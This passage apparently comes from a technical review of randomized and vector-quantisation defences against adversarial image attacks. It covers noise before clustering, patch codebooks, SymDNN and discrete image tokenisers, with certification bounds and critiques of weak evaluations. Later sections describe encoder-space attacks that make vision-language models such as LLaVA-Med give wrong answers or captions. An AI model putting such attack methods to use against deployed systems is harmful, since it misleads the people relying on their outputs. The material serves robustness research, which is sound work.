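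The experiments use s = 100. Step 2 picks the codewords one at a time, favouring noisy pixels far from the codewords already chosen, much as k-means++ picks its starting centres. Zhang and Liang left out the rounds of k-means that would normally follow so that they could attack the defence with gradients, but they suggest that a defender could restore them.

In the earlier example with codewords 20 and 200, raising a pixel from 105 to 113 without noise always changed its codeword from 20 to 200. With σ = 32, a pixel of 105 already becomes 200 in 44% of runs, and raising it to 113 increases this to 54%. A pixel of 20 becomes 200 in 0.25% of runs, and raising it to 28 increases this to 0.52%. The attacker gains little in either case. The drawback for the defender is that pixels near the border between the codewords now switch between dark and light from run to run, even without an attack.

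### From overlapping outputs to a guarantee

Each image now has a whole distribution of possible outputs. If the clean and the attacked image have nearly the same distribution, no classifier can treat them very differently. Zhang and Liang measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ P(u) · ln( P(u) / Q(u) )

Here P(u) is the probability that the clean image produces output u, and Q(u) is the probability that the attacked image does. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the example, D is 0.020 for the pixel near the border and 0.0009 for the pixel at its codeword. With noise alone, D would be ε²/(2σ²), or 0.031, for both. Clustering therefore hides the attacker's change very well when a pixel is close to a codeword, but only slightly when it is near a border.

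The guarantee also depends on the classifier's margin, which is the probability of the correct label minus the probability of the most likely wrong one, over the defence's randomness. The argument has three steps:

1. Processing can't increase the KL divergence, so D for the predicted labels is at most D for the images.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two distributions by at most √(D/2).
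3. The margin compares two probabilities, so an attack lowers it by at most 2√(D/2), which equals √(2D).

The correct label therefore remains the most likely one if √(2D) is less than the margin, or

D < margin² / 2

The defender can then run the whole procedure many times and take the most frequent label. Proposition 2 in the preprint reverses the required inequality, margin²/2 > D, and so would certify exactly the images that lack a guarantee. *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization* (Dong and Mao, 2023) states it correctly. If δ is the amount by which margin²/2 exceeds D, a vote over m runs with K classes gives the right label with probability at least 1 − K·exp(−2mδ²). With 1,000 classes and δ = 0.1, guaranteeing 99% takes 576 runs, each with a full pass through the network.

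### Why the certificate fails on photographs

The margin can't exceed 1, so D has to be below 0.5 for the certificate to prove anything. But the divergences of independent pixels add up. For an image with n pixels and q colour channels, the bound for noise alone is

D ≤ nqε² / (2σ²)

A colour photograph of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values. With σ = 32 and ε = 1, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store, the bound is 268,203/2,048, or about 131. The bound falls below 0.5 only if ε is less than 0.062 grey levels.

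On ImageNet, Zhang and Liang found that RandDisc's bound was about a third of the bound for noise alone. This raises the limit on ε only to about 0.11, and they report that the certificates guarantee nothing unless ε is below about 0.1. The certificates therefore cover only changes too small to save in an 8-bit file.

A sharper inequality would not help when noise is used alone. Moving every value by one level changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 518, or 16σ. Someone who had both images could tell which one a noisy copy came from with fewer than one error in a trillion. A guarantee for every possible classifier has to cover one that does this. Real classifiers are not built to tell these two images apart, so their accuracy under attack can be much higher than the guarantee suggests.

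MNIST digits are easier to certify because they have few pixels and most are close to black or white. With codewords of 0 and 1, σ = 0.15 and ε = 0.1, a black pixel contributes 0.22 to D with noise alone and 0.0025 with clustering. Even with clustering, 784 such pixels add up to 1.9, so Zhang and Liang shrink the image first. At ε = 0.1, they keep the brightest pixel from one 2 × 2 block in every 4 × 4 area, which leaves 49 pixels and reduces the total to 0.12.

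They report that certified accuracy with shrinking is always higher than the undefended network's accuracy under attack, which is 12.0% at ε = 0.1. However, the full bound has another term, sqε²/(2τ²), because the attacker also alters the pixels that become codewords. With the experiments' settings of s = 100 and τ = 0.15, this term alone is 22 at ε = 0.1, which is too large for any certificate. The term disappears if the codewords are chosen without looking at the image. The method allows this, so the calculation may have used fixed codewords.

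### Accuracy on ImageNet

Zhang and Liang tested RandDisc on 1,000 ImageNet photographs from a competition at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. An InceptionResNet-V2 network classified 99.3% of them correctly without an attack. Zhang and Liang set σ and τ to 32 grey levels and k to 5.

RandDisc has no useful gradient, so they attacked a smooth version called RandMix and tested the resulting images on both RandDisc and RandMix. RandMix replaces each noisy pixel with a weighted mean of all the codewords, as in Chen and colleagues' soft assignment, but with squared distances. PGD took ten steps and averaged 100 gradients at each step. The table gives robust accuracy for budgets of 1, 2 and 4 grey levels.

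| Defence | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Rounding to 2 bits | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30.7% | 9.8% | 2.3% |
| Noise only | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| RandMix | 60.7% | 48.3% | 28.3% |
| RandDisc | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

At ε = 1, noise alone does as well as RandDisc, since the 1.3-point difference between them is within the sampling error for 1,000 images. Clustering adds 16 points at ε = 2 and 18 at ε = 4. All three budgets are small compared with the noise, and the largest is half the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

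The comparison at ε = 1 changes somewhat if each method uses its best noise level, with RandMix then beating noise alone by 7.4 points. Without noise, RandMix's accuracy is very low, so choosing codewords at random from each image gives little protection by itself.

Clustering probably helps partly by removing the defender's own noise. With noise alone, the classifier receives pixel values typically 32 levels off. If the image has well-separated colours, clustering returns most pixels to the right codeword, as it did for the pixel with value 20. The defender can therefore use more noise against the attacker than the classifier could otherwise tolerate.

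Codewords taken from the image also did better than fixed ones. With eight fixed colours, RandMix's robust accuracy was 51.7%, 33.6% and 15.9% at the three budgets, compared with 60.3%, 48.8% and 30.5% with the image's own colours. At ε = 1 the fixed colours did worse than noise alone. Part of the difference may come from the number of codewords, because Zhang and Liang found that using fewer of them increases robustness.

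However, using fewer codewords or adding more noise lowers clean accuracy. With σ = 16 and k = 10, RandDisc lowered the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 97.1% to 88.6%, and RandMix lowered it to 92.7%. The experiments in the table used twice as much noise and half as many codewords, so the loss there was probably greater.

The same network and settings were also tested against the competition's three best attacks, with a budget of 8 levels. None of these attacks targeted RandDisc. Average accuracy was 72.4% with RandDisc, 68.2% with noise alone and 64.0% with rounding, so clustering added only about 4 points over noise alone. The best of the competition's top three defences averaged 55.1%.

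Combining the defence with adversarial training gave mixed results. On ImageNet, RandMix raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 18.4% to 62.9%, from 10.7% to 54.2% and from 5.8% to 39.5%. That network had been trained only against single-step attacks, so it had little robustness of its own. On MNIST, the random defences reduced the robustness of a network that had been trained against PGD and had 92.7% robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 without them.

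Sensor noise hardly affects a classifier behind RandDisc, since independent noise of 8 and 32 levels combines to only 33 levels. But RandDisc achieves this stability by adding four times as much noise as the sensor, so a defender worried only about random noise would do better to smooth the image.

### Clustering noisy patches

Dong and Mao extended RandDisc from single pixels to square patches, hoping that patches contain more structure for the codebook to capture. Unlike defences with patch codebooks learned in advance, theirs makes a new codebook for each image. The simpler version, patched RandDisc or pRD, has four steps:

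1. Cut the image into patches of s × s pixels that do not overlap.
2. Add Gaussian noise to every patch and run k-means on the noisy patches.
3. Add fresh noise to each original patch and find the nearest centre.
4. Put that centre in the patch's place.

Sliding-window RandDisc, or swRD, takes an s × s patch at every possible position, so most pixels belong to s² patches. A 32 × 32 image has 900 overlapping patches of 3 × 3 pixels. swRD again assigns each patch to its nearest centre, and each pixel becomes a weighted mean of the values that these centres give it. The weight of a patch p with centre c is proportional to exp(−β‖p − c‖²), so patches that resemble their centres get more weight.

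Dong and Mao tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 (a fairly small network) trained on clean images. The attack was PGD with 20 steps. MART and fast adversarial training are two forms of adversarial training.

| Defence | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 83.07% | 74.25% | 65.39% | 57.57% | 32.19% |
| Fast adversarial training | 85.51% | 73.67% | 65.33% | 58.65% | 22.08% |
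| RandDisc, k = 10 | 82.64% | 59.10% | 40.68% | 19.77% | 3.54% |
| RandDisc, k = 25 | 86.34% | 47.31% | 17.12% | 2.16% | 0.07% |
| pRD, 2 × 2, k = 10 | 62.84% | 59.11% | 56.65% | 52.82% | 45.29% |
| swRD, 3 × 3, k = 25 | 81.03% | 75.32% | 71.46% | 66.88% | 56.03% |
| swRD, 4 × 4, k = 25 | 77.57% | 74.03% | 71.16% | 68.04% | 62.04% |

RandDisc does poorly in this second test. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 levels, it keeps 19.77% accuracy with 10 codewords and almost none with 25. Dong and Mao do not state how much noise they added. If they added 4 levels, as they did for their own methods, RandDisc had far less noise than in the ImageNet experiments.

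The figures for swRD are remarkable if they are right. An ordinary ResNet-18 with swRD in front would have 66.88% robust accuracy at ε = 8, more than any WideResNet-34-10 model in the list that Croce and colleagues distribute. Those models are larger and adversarially trained, but they were tested against harder attacks.

There is good reason to doubt the result, because the attack may have been weak. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 levels lowers the accuracy of swRD with 4 × 4 patches by only 6 points, but it lowers the accuracy of the two adversarially trained networks by 25 and 37 points. Accuracy that barely falls as the budget grows is a typical sign of a weak attack. Dong and Mao also do not say how PGD takes gradients through the clustering, and doing this carelessly could leave the attack with almost no useful information.

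The weights in swRD may make this worse. For CIFAR-10, β is 0.1, and the noise level of 4 implies pixel values from 0 to 255. Suppose two 3 × 3 colour patches differ from their centres by about 10 levels per value, with squared distances of 2,700 and 2,800. The first patch then gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of the second. In effect, each pixel is copied from the best-matching patch and changes abruptly when another patch matches better. A gradient doesn't capture these changes, so Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, would be a quick way to check the result.

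Dong and Mao also claim that their methods have higher certified accuracy than RandDisc at large budgets because the KL divergence is lower. They estimated the divergence by drawing 10,000 codebooks for a clean image and for its attacked version, fitting a mixture of bell curves to each set, and comparing the mixtures. They say the estimates are highly sensitive to the number of curves, which they set at 2 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10. A more fundamental problem is that the estimates cover only the perturbation PGD found, while a certificate has to cover every perturbation within the budget.

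In pRD, a bound on the codebook's divergence that holds for every perturbation is far too large for the certificate, which requires a bound below 0.5. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image adds ε²/(2τ²) to the bound, so with ε = 8 and τ = 4 the total is 6,144.

k-means also removes much of the randomness that the argument relies on. RandDisc's codewords are single noisy pixels, so each keeps the full noise. A pRD codeword is the mean of many noisy patches. With 256 patches and 10 centres, the average group has about 26 patches, and the noise in its mean falls from 4 levels to about 0.8. If an attacker brightens the whole image by 8 levels, the codewords still move by 8, ten times the remaining noise. Some randomness remains in where k-means starts and in how it assigns the patches, but the defender's noise no longer hides such a shift.

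### Uniform noise before rounding

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) proposed Randomized Squeezing in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*. It adds a random number between −δ and δ to every pixel value, clips the values to between 0 and 1, and applies one of two methods from Xu and colleagues, either rounding to fixed levels or smoothing.

Noise helps against attackers who do not know about the defence, and adding rounding to it makes almost no difference. On ImageNet, 4-bit rounding alone gave 52.11% accuracy, averaged over nine attacks. With δ = 0.1, noise followed by rounding gave 67.88%, and noise alone gave 67.82%. Noise alone also had better clean accuracy, 64% compared with 61%. This fits Dziedzic and Krishnan's finding that almost any disturbance undoes an attack that stops as soon as the model misclassifies the input.

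On CIFAR-10 with 4-bit rounding and δ = 0.05, adding random noise raised average accuracy under these attacks from 44.82% to 48.92% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.11% to 81.27%. On MNIST with 1-bit rounding and δ = 0.2, it slightly lowered both.

Sharad and colleagues then attacked the defence with BPDA and gradient averaging on 100 ImageNet photographs, aiming to make the network predict a randomly chosen class. The attack had no fixed budget, so they measured how many iterations and how large a perturbation it needed. Against rounding without noise, the predicted probability of the chosen class reached 0.8 in fewer than 20 iterations. Against Randomized Squeezing, it reached 0.6 after about 45 iterations with δ = 0.1 and 140 with δ = 0.2.

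The extra iterations only slow the attacker down, and the larger perturbations are a modest benefit. On the paper's normalised L2 scale, an attacker could confidently fool the defences that had no randomness with a perturbation below 0.02, but needed more than 0.025 at one noise level and more than 0.035 at the other. Noise without rounding required slightly larger perturbations still, so rounding brought no benefit here either. Sharad and colleagues conclude that none of the random defences they tested stops a white-box attacker, though the delay might help where attackers have little time.

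### Do random defences need special attacks?

Averaging gradients takes a lot of computation, but attackers can break some random defences without it. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested this on five defences that earlier researchers had broken with averaging. They used a single gradient per step, often with smaller steps, and never computed more gradients in total than the original attacks. Their attacks succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of the images. Each step of PGD draws new randomness, so the errors partly cancel over many steps even without explicit averaging.

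Averaging gradients did help the attacker against heavy noise. With Gaussian noise of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 128 grey levels, an attack of 100 steps that averaged ten gradients per step made the network predict the attacker's chosen class for 40.3% of the images. An attack of 1,000 steps with one gradient each did so for 34.8%. Gao and colleagues did not test RandDisc, whose noise on ImageNet was only a quarter as strong but whose codewords are also random.

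They also argue that random preprocessing is robust only because it confuses the classifier, so the robustness disappears once the classifier adapts to the randomness. In their example, each input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The classifier predicts the class from the sign. The defence adds noise with a mean of 1, which shifts the inputs up by 1 on average. Retraining moves the decision boundary to compensate for this shift, and a majority vote over many runs cancels the remaining noise.

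Their formulas give the following figures for ε = 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The middle column shows the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack, which is the measure Gao and colleagues use. The last column covers all inputs.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct inputs that stay correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
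| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise and retraining | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retraining and majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Adding noise before clustering helps at first by the paper's measure, but the benefit then disappears. That measure leaves out the many inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack because of the noise. The noise never improves robust accuracy, which counts them as errors.

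A one-dimensional model with a single border can't show what happens in a deep network. On ImageNet, noise alone raised robust accuracy over all images from 16.0% to 57.3% at ε = 1, which the model does not predict. Noise may blur away small regions around an image where the network gives a wrong label, which the model does not include. The attack may also have been too weak.

Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks on Imagenette. They tested Gaussian noise and up to six transformations from BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of changes to each image. Training the network further on the transformed images raised its accuracy on unattacked images, but made attacks succeed more often in both cases. After this training, nearly all attacks succeeded with the BaRT transformations.

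Dong and Mao report the opposite for swRD. Training the classifier on quantised images raised both its clean and its robust accuracy, and robust accuracy reached 81.45% at ε = 16 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. That figure probably reflects a weak attack, since it was reached at twice the usual perturbation budget without adversarial training. Clustering might still behave differently from the defences that Gao and colleagues tested, since Chen and colleagues also gained robustness by retraining on quantised images, though at a much smaller perturbation budget.

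### How much a better attack can change

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, showed that the measured robustness of a random defence depends strongly on how the attacker computes gradients. They attacked their own version of BaRT on Imagenette with ε = 16/255, 40 steps and gradient averaging, and changed only the way gradients passed through the transformations. Robust accuracy was 52.32% when the attack used BPDA with small networks trained to imitate the transformations, as BaRT's designers had done. Replacing these networks with the identity function lowered it to 36.49%. Using exact gradients where they exist and the trained networks elsewhere lowered it to 25.24%.

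They then built a defence using only differentiable transformations, tuned it to be as robust as possible, and still defeated it with a better attack. The table gives the defence's accuracy on Imagenette at ε = 16/255 and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| AutoAttack with gradient averaging | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| PGD with gradient averaging | 70.79% | 33.83% |
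| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

The new attack averages the network's class scores over the random draws before it computes the loss, and maximises the lead of the highest-scoring wrong class over the correct one. It gives more weight to gradients that bypass some of the network's layers, because those gradients agree better between draws. It also uses momentum, so each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones and random errors cancel out. Without momentum, the attack left accuracy on Imagenette at 51%. It needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy stopped falling.

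Zhang and Liang stopped their attack on RandDisc too early, after ten steps. They tried a second loss function, which gave similar results, and averaged ten times as many gradients per step as Sitawarin and colleagues did in their comparison of momentum methods, but the extra averaging can't make up for taking so few steps.

Sitawarin and colleagues also point out that the attack on RandDisc used approximate gradients and may therefore have been weaker than necessary. RandMix can approximate RandDisc poorly on photographs. Suppose a noisy pixel lies between two codewords, 20 levels from one and 40 from the other. RandDisc moves it all the way to the nearer codeword, while RandMix, with the settings used, moves it by less than one level. RandDisc's true robust accuracy at ε = 2 could therefore be much lower than 46.0%. The attack on RandMix used its true gradients, so this objection does not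 apply to its results, but ten steps may be too few there as well.

Adversarial training could in principle make a random defence more robust, but it needs a strong, fast attack. Sitawarin and colleagues trained their defence against 50 steps of the new attack, five times the usual number. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 29.91% to 41.30%, but two adversarially trained networks without random transformations reached 45.30% and 46.89%. On Imagenette, robust accuracy rose only from 6.34% to 8.68%.

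## Patch codebooks learned in advance

Photographs contain too many colours for a codebook of single colours to keep its codewords well apart. Small patches are more promising because those found in photographs cover a much smaller share of the possible values. A grey patch of 2 × 2 pixels can take 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, values, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so most of these combinations almost never occur. A defender can leave them out of the codebook, which allows the codewords to lie further apart while most natural patches still have one nearby.

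A codebook of this kind removes changes that look unnatural. Suppose all the codewords near a flat patch of 100, 100, 100, 100 are also flat. If an attacker turns the patch into a checkerboard of 108, 92, 92, 108, the nearest codeword is still the flat patch at 100. But raising all four values to 108 produces another natural patch, and a codebook with a codeword at 108 passes the whole change on to the classifier.

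An attacker who must shift whole patches loses some power. For example, a score might be a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of equal size and random signs. If the attacker must shift all four values of a patch together, they can typically move the score by 1,152 times the effect of a single value, down from 3,072. Random noise also loses power, because only its mean over each patch gets through, and its typical effect falls from 55 to 28 times that of a single value. The attacker's advantage over random noise therefore falls only from 55-fold to 42-fold.

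### How far an attacker can move a patch

Under an L∞ budget, an attacker can change each of a patch's m values by ε, which moves the patch a Euclidean distance of

√(m · ε²) = ε√m

A 4 × 4 colour patch has 48 values, so at ε = 8/255 this distance, ε√m, is 0.0314 × 6.93, or about 0.22 on the 0-to-1 scale. If a patch matches its codeword exactly, the defender needs codewords more than 0.43 apart to rule out every attack by distance alone. If the patch is at distance a from its codeword, the gap must be more than 2(a + ε√m).

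The attacker can move the full 0.22 towards another codeword only if the two codewords differ equally in all 48 values. If they differ in just one column of four pixels, which holds 12 values, the attacker can move only ε√12, or 0.11, towards the other codeword.

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 also moves the patch by about 0.22, but in a random direction, so it typically moves the patch only 0.03 along the line to any particular codeword. Suppose two codewords differ by 16 grey levels in every value. An attacker with a budget of 8 levels can just reach the border between them, while the noise crosses it about twice in a trillion draws. If the patches are single grey pixels and the codewords are 16 levels apart, the same noise crosses the border in 16% of draws. Larger patches can therefore help greatly against random noise without making the attacker's task harder.

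### SymDNN: k-means on small patches

Dey, Dasgupta and Chakrabarti (2022), in *SymDNN*, developed a patch defence for embedded devices, which have little memory and computing power. The defender builds the codebook once:

1. Cut the training images into 2 × 2 patches, separately in each colour channel, so that every patch has four values.
2. Pool the patches, about 38.5 million for CIFAR-10, and run k-means on them.
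3. Store the cluster centres, usually 2,048 of them, as codewords.

The device then replaces each patch of a new image with its nearest codeword and passes the result to an ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining. A randomized version picks one of the 25 nearest codewords instead. An attacker can't move the codewords because SymDNN learns its codebook in advance, whereas pRD and swRD make a new one for every image.

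The codebook preserves nearly all the detail a classifier needs. On ImageNet, 2,048 codewords lowered the clean accuracy of three networks by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, and 512 codewords by about one point. A codebook learned from ImageNet also gave 88.73% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99.07% on MNIST, so small patches seem to be similar across datasets. Larger patches are harder to represent. According to the *Supplementary Material for SymDNN* (2022), ResNet-152 reached 46% accuracy with 4 × 4 patches and 512 codewords, compared with 70% with 2 × 2 patches and 2,048 codewords.

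Dey and colleagues' results suggest that many of their codewords are close together, although they describe them as mostly well separated. Choosing at random among the 25 nearest codewords, from a codebook of 2,048, lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses) by less than 0.6 points, so those 25 codewords are probably very similar. Suppose 64 of the 2,048 are flat patches spread evenly from black to white, which puts them 4 levels apart. An attacker who brightens a flat patch by 8 levels then moves it two codewords along, which preserves the whole change.

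A smaller codebook leaves wider gaps between codewords. On MNIST, Dey and colleagues measured the highest robust accuracy with few codewords. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) reports that a small codebook also resists attacks better for agents trained by trial and error, while a large one gives results close to those with no quantisation.

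### SymDNN under attack

The next table gives SymDNN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20 and 2,048 codewords. The attacker always knew the classifier, but knew about SymDNN in only some of the tests. APGD is a form of PGD that sets its own step size, and is used here with three different goals. The attacks whose names end in FGSM extend the fast gradient sign method.

| Attack | ε = 4/255, defence unknown | ε = 4/255, defence known | ε = 8/255, defence unknown | ε = 8/255, defence known |
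|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 49% | 42% | 48% | 23% |
| AutoAttack | 37% | 26% | 10% | 21% |
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 51% | 38% | 15% | 30% |
| APGD, DLR loss | 34% | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| APGD, targeted | 33% | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| PGD with gradient averaging | 41% | 63% | 10% | 51% |
| RFGSM | 40% | 62% | 10% | 46% |
| MI-FGSM | 38% | 63% | 12% | 44% |
| DI-FGSM | 39% | 58% | 8% | 40% |
| TI-FGSM | 58% | 63% | 28% | 45% |
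| Jitter | 30% | 51% | 30% | 51% |

At ε = 8/255, eight of the eleven attacks did less damage when the attacker knew about the defence. An attacker can always ignore that knowledge, so those attacks were not working properly. Dey and colleagues accept that obfuscated gradients may explain the accuracy in this setting, except under BPDA. Three of the attacks also have identical results at both budgets, which suggests that either they failed to use the larger budget or the figures contain a mistake.

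Dey and colleagues emphasise the 23% accuracy under BPDA most. They argue that SymDNN is hard to approximate because its codebook comes from a huge set of patches, and that averaging over its random choices would take as much computation as learning the codebook. But a white-box attacker already knows the codebook and can approximate the patch replacement with the identity function. Averaging only requires running the defence several times per step. The BPDA attack was also weak, since it left the undefended classifier with 8% accuracy, while AutoAttack reduced it to zero.

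SymDNN's robust accuracy is at most 8% at ε = 8/255 and 26% at ε = 4/255, the lowest figures any of these attackers achieved. The 8% figure is in doubt because a second table in the paper reports 49% under AutoAttack instead of 10% for the same stated setting, with ε = 8/255 and the defence unknown to the attacker. The lowest figure in that table is 20%. An adversarially trained network kept 50% under AutoAttack in the same comparison, but it takes up far more memory.

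None of the attackers in the remaining tests knew about the defence.

| Dataset and budget | Attack | Accuracy without SymDNN | Accuracy with SymDNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack and five gradient attacks | 95.6–96.5% | 98.05% |
| MNIST, L∞, 16/255 | The same six | 85.5–87.0% | 93.6–94.0% |
| MNIST, L∞, 32/255 | The same six | 22.4–31.0% | 68.6–69.8% |
| MNIST, 1 to 10 pixels | OnePixel | 94.2–98.6% | 94.6–98.6% |
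| CIFAR-10, L2, 8/255 | AutoAttack, FAB and three forms of APGD | 57–58% | 81–85% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 8/255 | Square Attack | 79% | 86% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 0% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | Two forms of PGD, Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 68.5–68.75% |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 0% | 31.25% |

On MNIST, rounding to black and white seems to do better than SymDNN. Rounding kept 75.39% accuracy at a budget of 0.3 against an attacker who knew about it. SymDNN kept about 69% at 32/255, or 0.125, against attackers who didn't know about SymDNN, though the classifiers were different. The L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is a sixteenth of the 0.5 that *RobustBench* uses. Dey and colleagues call the ImageNet tests preliminary and give no budget for them. Several of the figures are exact multiples of one sixteenth, so the sample may have been as small as 16 images.

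### Tokenisers: clustering what an encoder produces

k-means on raw patches can only use whatever clusters the patches happen to form. A vector-quantised image tokeniser first learns a representation in which to cluster. A neural network called the encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, and the tokeniser replaces each vector with its nearest codeword. A second network, the decoder, can rebuild an approximate image from the codewords. Image generators and some chatbots that accept pictures work with the codewords' index numbers, called tokens, in place of pixels.

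Training adjusts the networks and the codebook together. For an encoder output z and its nearest codeword c, the usual loss is

L = reconstruction error + ‖sg[z] − c‖² + β‖z − sg[c]‖²

where sg[ ] marks a quantity that the training step treats as fixed, and β is typically 0.25. The second term pulls the codeword towards the vectors assigned to it, and the third pulls the vectors towards the codeword.

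*Global Context with Discrete Diffusion in Vector Quantised Modelling for Image Generation* (2021) compares this training to k-means, with the codewords as cluster centres. Ordinary k-means moves a centre to the mean of its group, while the tokeniser moves it part of the way after each batch of images. If a codeword is at 10 and the new vectors assigned to it average 14, a step of one tenth takes it to 10.4. However, the vectors also move, because the encoder keeps changing. The 2021 paper notes that codewords often can't keep up and that most of them go unused.

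Quantisation has no useful gradient, so training copies the gradient at the quantised vector c back to the unquantised vector z unchanged. An attacker can do the same to get gradients through the tokeniser. This is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), with the identity function replacing quantisation in the backward pass.

### Codewords and random noise

In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) gave a classifier codewords as input. Vision transformers cut an image into patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and convert each into a vector. Mao and colleagues added a codeword from a tokeniser to each patch's vector, and also tried codewords alone. The tokeniser had 1,024 codewords for networks trained only on ImageNet, and 8,192 for those trained first on ImageNet-21K, a collection about 11 times as large. The table shows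 results for a mid-sized transformer, ViT-B. The ImageNet-C score measures errors on corrupted photographs, so lower is better, and it is scaled so that an older network, AlexNet, scores 100.

| Training data | Input | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Pixels | 78.73% | 53.51 | 28.60% |
| | Codewords | 78.67% | 55.21 | 39.10% |
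| | Both | 79.48% | 46.22 | 34.59% |
| ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | Pixels | 84.20% | 49.62 | 37.83% |
| | Codewords | 83.40% | 45.86 | 44.72% |
| | Both | 84.43% | 38.74 | 41.91% |

Using both inputs helps against random noise. With the smaller training set, the error score fell from 43.0 to 36.9 for Gaussian noise, from 47.2 to 38.6 for shot noise and from 44.4 to 36.0 for impulse noise. With the larger set, each score fell by about 17 points.

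With the smaller training set, codewords alone did slightly worse than pixels alone, and the improvement came from combining the two, so the codebook isn't simply filtering out the corruption. Mao and colleagues attribute the improvement to shape, because codewords lose fine texture and the network has to rely more on how the parts of an object fit together. This would also explain the gains on sketches. The raw pixels restore small objects and other details that the codewords miss. Quantisation seems to matter, since replacing the codewords with continuous features from a network of the same design gave error scores of 57.6 to 58.7, worse than using pixels alone.

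Mao and colleagues did not test any attacks, so adversarial robustness remains an open question. ImageNet-A, one of their datasets, consists of unaltered photographs that classifiers often mislabel, although it is described as adversarial. Accuracy on it barely changed when the network used both pixels and codewords (16.92% to 17.20%), and fell to 14.77% with codewords alone. An attacker could also bypass the codebook in the combined network by altering the raw pixels.

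### Attacks on the encoder

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, attacked tokenisers directly. Their attack looks for a perturbation δ within the budget that moves the encoder's output vectors hᵢ as far as possible:

maximise Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖²

The attacker needs the encoder but not labels, the codebook or access to the model that uses the tokens. At ε = 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, quantisation gave no measurable protection to a classifier built on UniTok, a tokeniser trained on 1.28 billion captioned images. The attack reduced the classifier's ImageNet accuracy from 67.3% to 0.0%. AutoAttack, which used labels and targeted the whole classifier, also reduced accuracy to 0.0% on ImageNet, Imagenette and Caltech101, a collection of photographs of objects.

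One reason is that an encoder can give the attacker much more room than a raw patch does. In TiTok, another tokeniser that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested, a token has no fixed place in the image and can depend on all of it. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so an attacker can move the encoder's input by ε√196,608, or about 443ε. This is 64 times the distance available in a 4 × 4 colour patch, and the encoder may amplify the change further. A raw patch can move by at most ε√m, but an encoder's output has no such limit unless training makes the encoder insensitive to small changes.

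Changing tokens is not enough to cause an error. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked TiTok at ε = 4/255, even the unsuccessful attacks changed about 125 of an image's 128 tokens. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, investigated why with LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images. They compared three perturbations of up to four grey levels:

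- Random noise changed 75% of the tokens and did no harm.
- An attack that stopped pushing a vector once its token had changed altered nearly all the tokens, but 98% of the answers stayed correct.
- An attack that kept pushing also altered nearly all the tokens, moved the vectors about twice as far, and left only 1% of the answers correct.

A vector that has just crossed the border between two codewords is almost equally close to both, so the new codeword is often a good substitute. This fits SymDNN's small loss of accuracy when it chose among 25 neighbours. Tokenisers can therefore tolerate random noise even when the tokens change, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of robustness.

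An attacker can also choose where the vectors go. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) proposes a codebook of 512 codewords against poisoned training images, on the grounds that an attacker cannot precisely control which codewords the defence selects. Bhagwatkar and colleagues came close to such control at ε = 4/255 by moving an image's vectors towards those of another image. In one example, a model captioned a photograph of a train as a panda in a zoo. They attacked trained models with full knowledge of the encoder, so the claim might still hold for a poisoner who doesn't know the tokeniser.

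### Rebuilding the image does not remove the attack

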